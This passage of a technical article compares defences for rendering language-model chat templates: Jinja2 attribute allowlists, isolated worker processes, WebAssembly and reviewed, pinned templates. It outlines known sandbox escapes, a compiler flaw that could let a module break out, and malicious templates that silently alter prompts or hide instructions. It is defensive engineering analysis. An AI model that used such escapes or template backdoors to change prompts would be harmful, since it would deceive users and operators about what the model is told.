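    def is_safe_attribute(self, obj, attr, value):
        return type(obj) is str and attr in ALLOWED
```

The example renders normally in this environment. Other templates would need a longer list that includes, for example, the `items` method of dictionaries and `loop.first`, which is true on the first pass through a loop. lbliii, who develops another Python template engine, built this approach into that engine's sandbox. A host program can list the attributes that templates may read, and the engine adds safe methods for collections.

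Judging by the code, such a list would have stopped four of the five known escapes. In all four, the template had to get a string's `format` or `format_map` method, and in each vulnerable version the lookup called `is_safe_attribute` before returning that method, even in the faulty `|attr` filter.

The list would not have stopped the file-name escape, and it would not stop a future escape through code that never calls `is_safe_attribute`. LangChain's own fix had this kind of gap. OSV's *LangChain has incomplete f-string validation in prompt templates* (2026) reports that some of its template classes skipped the new attribute check until the developers fixed them in April 2026.

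A stricter list does nothing about nested loops or hidden instructions, since neither needs a forbidden attribute.

### A separate process

The host program can also hand the rendering to a worker, a small process with few privileges. It sends the worker the template and the messages as JSON and gets the finished text back. The operating system blocks the worker from the network and most files, and limits its memory. If the worker takes too long, the host program kills it.

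The example works without changes because the worker runs the same Jinja2 and the messages are already plain data. The host program has to pass on any error a template raises and convert any other Python objects to plain data before sending them.

Isolation can fail through careless setup:

- Python's `multiprocessing` module used to create workers on Linux by copying the parent process, and this was the default until Python 3.14. Such a worker starts with a copy of the parent's memory, including any keys.
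- A newly started process normally inherits the parent's environment variables unless the host program removes them.
- If a worker serves several users, a template that escapes during one rendering could stay in the process and read the next conversation.

Using a new worker for each rendering avoids the last problem, but starting Python and loading Jinja2 might add a tenth of a second to each request. A permanent worker for each model is faster and still keeps one model's template away from conversations with another model.

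If the worker rendering the template is well isolated, an attacker gains very little by escaping the sandbox. Escaped code can read the conversation the template was formatting and return any prompt, but the template could do both without escaping. The dispute over how likely escapes are therefore matters much less.

The outer boundary can fail too. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) describes a flaw that exposed files on the host computer to code inside Docker's sandbox. Even a virtual machine, which simulates a whole computer, is not a perfect barrier. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a kernel flaw let a virtual machine read the host's memory in live sandboxes run by the hosting company Vercel. Researchers also ran code on the host, but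 only in laboratory tests.

But an attacker now needs two flaws at the same time. Suppose that a server has a usable Jinja2 escape 10% of the time and a usable flaw in the outer boundary 5% of the time. If the two are unrelated, the server is exposed to both

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

or 0.5% of the time. The percentages are invented, and an operator who updates everything late will have both flaws together more often. Still, the second boundary helps unless it fails nearly all the time.

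### WebAssembly

WebAssembly can provide a boundary without a separate process. A WebAssembly program, called a module, can use only its own memory and the functions the host program gives it. If the host provides no function for opening files, the module can't open any. A developer could compile Python and Jinja2 into one module and run every template inside it.

The example would again work without changes. If a smaller engine replaced Python, the developer would have to reproduce `split` and `strip` exactly. A small difference, such as which characters count as spaces, would change the prompt without causing an error.

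The two Wasmtime flaws of October 2026 show that this boundary can also break. The maintainers rated both 9.9 out of 10. Both were in Cranelift, the compiler that turns modules into machine code. One affected only ARM64 processors. The other affected every type, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026) explains how it worked:

1. Cranelift numbers the intermediate values in a function and packs each number into a limited number of bits.
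2. In a very large or specially written function, a number could grow too big for its space, and Cranelift gave no error.
3. Cranelift then used the wrong value and produced faulty machine code, which could treat one type of data as another.
4. An attacker who controlled the result might get out of the sandbox.

The Hacker News points out that an attacker can exploit the flaws only if Wasmtime compiles a module they control. This makes the flaws weaker evidence against using WebAssembly to render chat templates than they first appear. If the host program always uses the same module and passes the template in as data, the template's author can't choose what Cranelift compiles. A service that turned each template into its own module would be more exposed.

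The flaws do show how much maintenance the boundary needs. On 4 December, the project fixed another critical flaw in Cranelift, scored 9.8 in OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026). It affected the versions that had fixed the October flaws, so operators had to install two urgent updates in less than seven weeks. Wasmtime has had at least five critical flaws in 2026, as many as Jinja2 has had escapes in ten years, but Wasmtime's maintainers have also searched much harder.

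Wasmtime can limit a module's work with an allowance called fuel, which helps against templates that never finish. However, a minor flaw listed on the same day let a module stall the host because certain lists used no fuel.

Template engines rewritten outside Python remove access to Python's objects, but templates can still alter prompts. These engines can also have vulnerabilities of their own. BeyondMachines' *LangChainGo template injection vulnerability enables arbitrary file access* reports that one in Gonja, a Go version of Jinja2, let templates read any file on a server.

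### Reviewed and pinned templates

The last measure restricts which templates can run. In pinning, someone reads and approves a template, and the host program stores its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the exact text. The program then refuses any template with a different hash. Alternatively, the program can include its own approved copy and ignore the template that comes with the model.

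The example would pass review easily and render as before. But if its publisher later replaced `strip` with `rstrip`, which removes spaces only at the end, the hash would change, and the program would reject the new version until somebody had read it. If the change fixed a bug, users would have to wait for the fix.

Pinning a template without review preserves any flaw it had on the first day, but it does block later changes. One of the attackers in November 2026 changed the templates of models already on Hugging Face, and a program that had pinned the earlier hashes would have rejected the new versions.

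The amount of reading depends on who does it. If each of the 3,130 distinct templates that Fogel and colleagues counted took half an hour, one person could read them all in 1,565 hours, or about 39 weeks at 40 hours a week. A large platform could assign someone to do this. A company that uses ten models needs to read only ten templates, plus any changes to them.

Without a shared list of approved templates, every company has to do this work itself. Fogel and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, where the SLSA standard lets developers prove cryptographically where a program came from and how it was built. Open models have no equivalent for their templates.

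LangChain has adopted the simplest version of this policy for its functions that load saved objects, which now reject Jinja2 templates by default, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373*. Even the harmless example wouldn't run there until a developer turned the block off. A chat server can't follow such a rule unless it has another way to format conversations.

Review is the only one of the four measures that can stop a template from altering prompts. It depends on a reviewer noticing a few malicious lines in a long file, and an attacker can disguise them. The review policy also has to cover every source of templates, including those that arrive with a request.

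### Comparing the measures

Much of the remaining argument is about how many templates each safeguard would break and how much delay it would add. Researchers could test this by rendering the same conversations with each of the 3,130 templates under each safeguard, counting the outputs that match those of the ordinary sandbox, and recording the added delay. If a short allowlist or an isolated worker handled almost all the templates correctly, it would be hard to argue that the default sandbox is the best that users can expect. If hundreds of templates failed, other projects would have reason to treat LangChain's retreat as a warning.

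Reviewing templates is the measure that limits altered prompts, but a figure for how often reviewers catch a hidden instruction is missing. An experiment could measure this by mixing disguised backdoors into a set of genuine templates and giving reviewers a realistic amount of time to check them.

| Measure | Escape | Resource exhaustion | Altered prompts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter subclass | An allowlist would have stopped four of the five known escapes | Not stopped | Not stopped | Maintaining the list; a total ban breaks templates like the example |
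| Separate process with few privileges | Contained, unless the attacker also breaks the outer boundary | Contained by limits on time and memory | Not stopped | Some delay, careful setup, and only plain data as input |
| WebAssembly | Contained, unless the runtime has a flaw that the template can reach | Mostly contained by limits on memory and fuel | Not stopped | Building the module and installing frequent security updates |
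| Reviewed and pinned templates | Stopped if the reviewer notices the attack | Stopped if the reviewer notices the attack | Stopped if the reviewer notices the added or changed text | Reading every template and every change to it |
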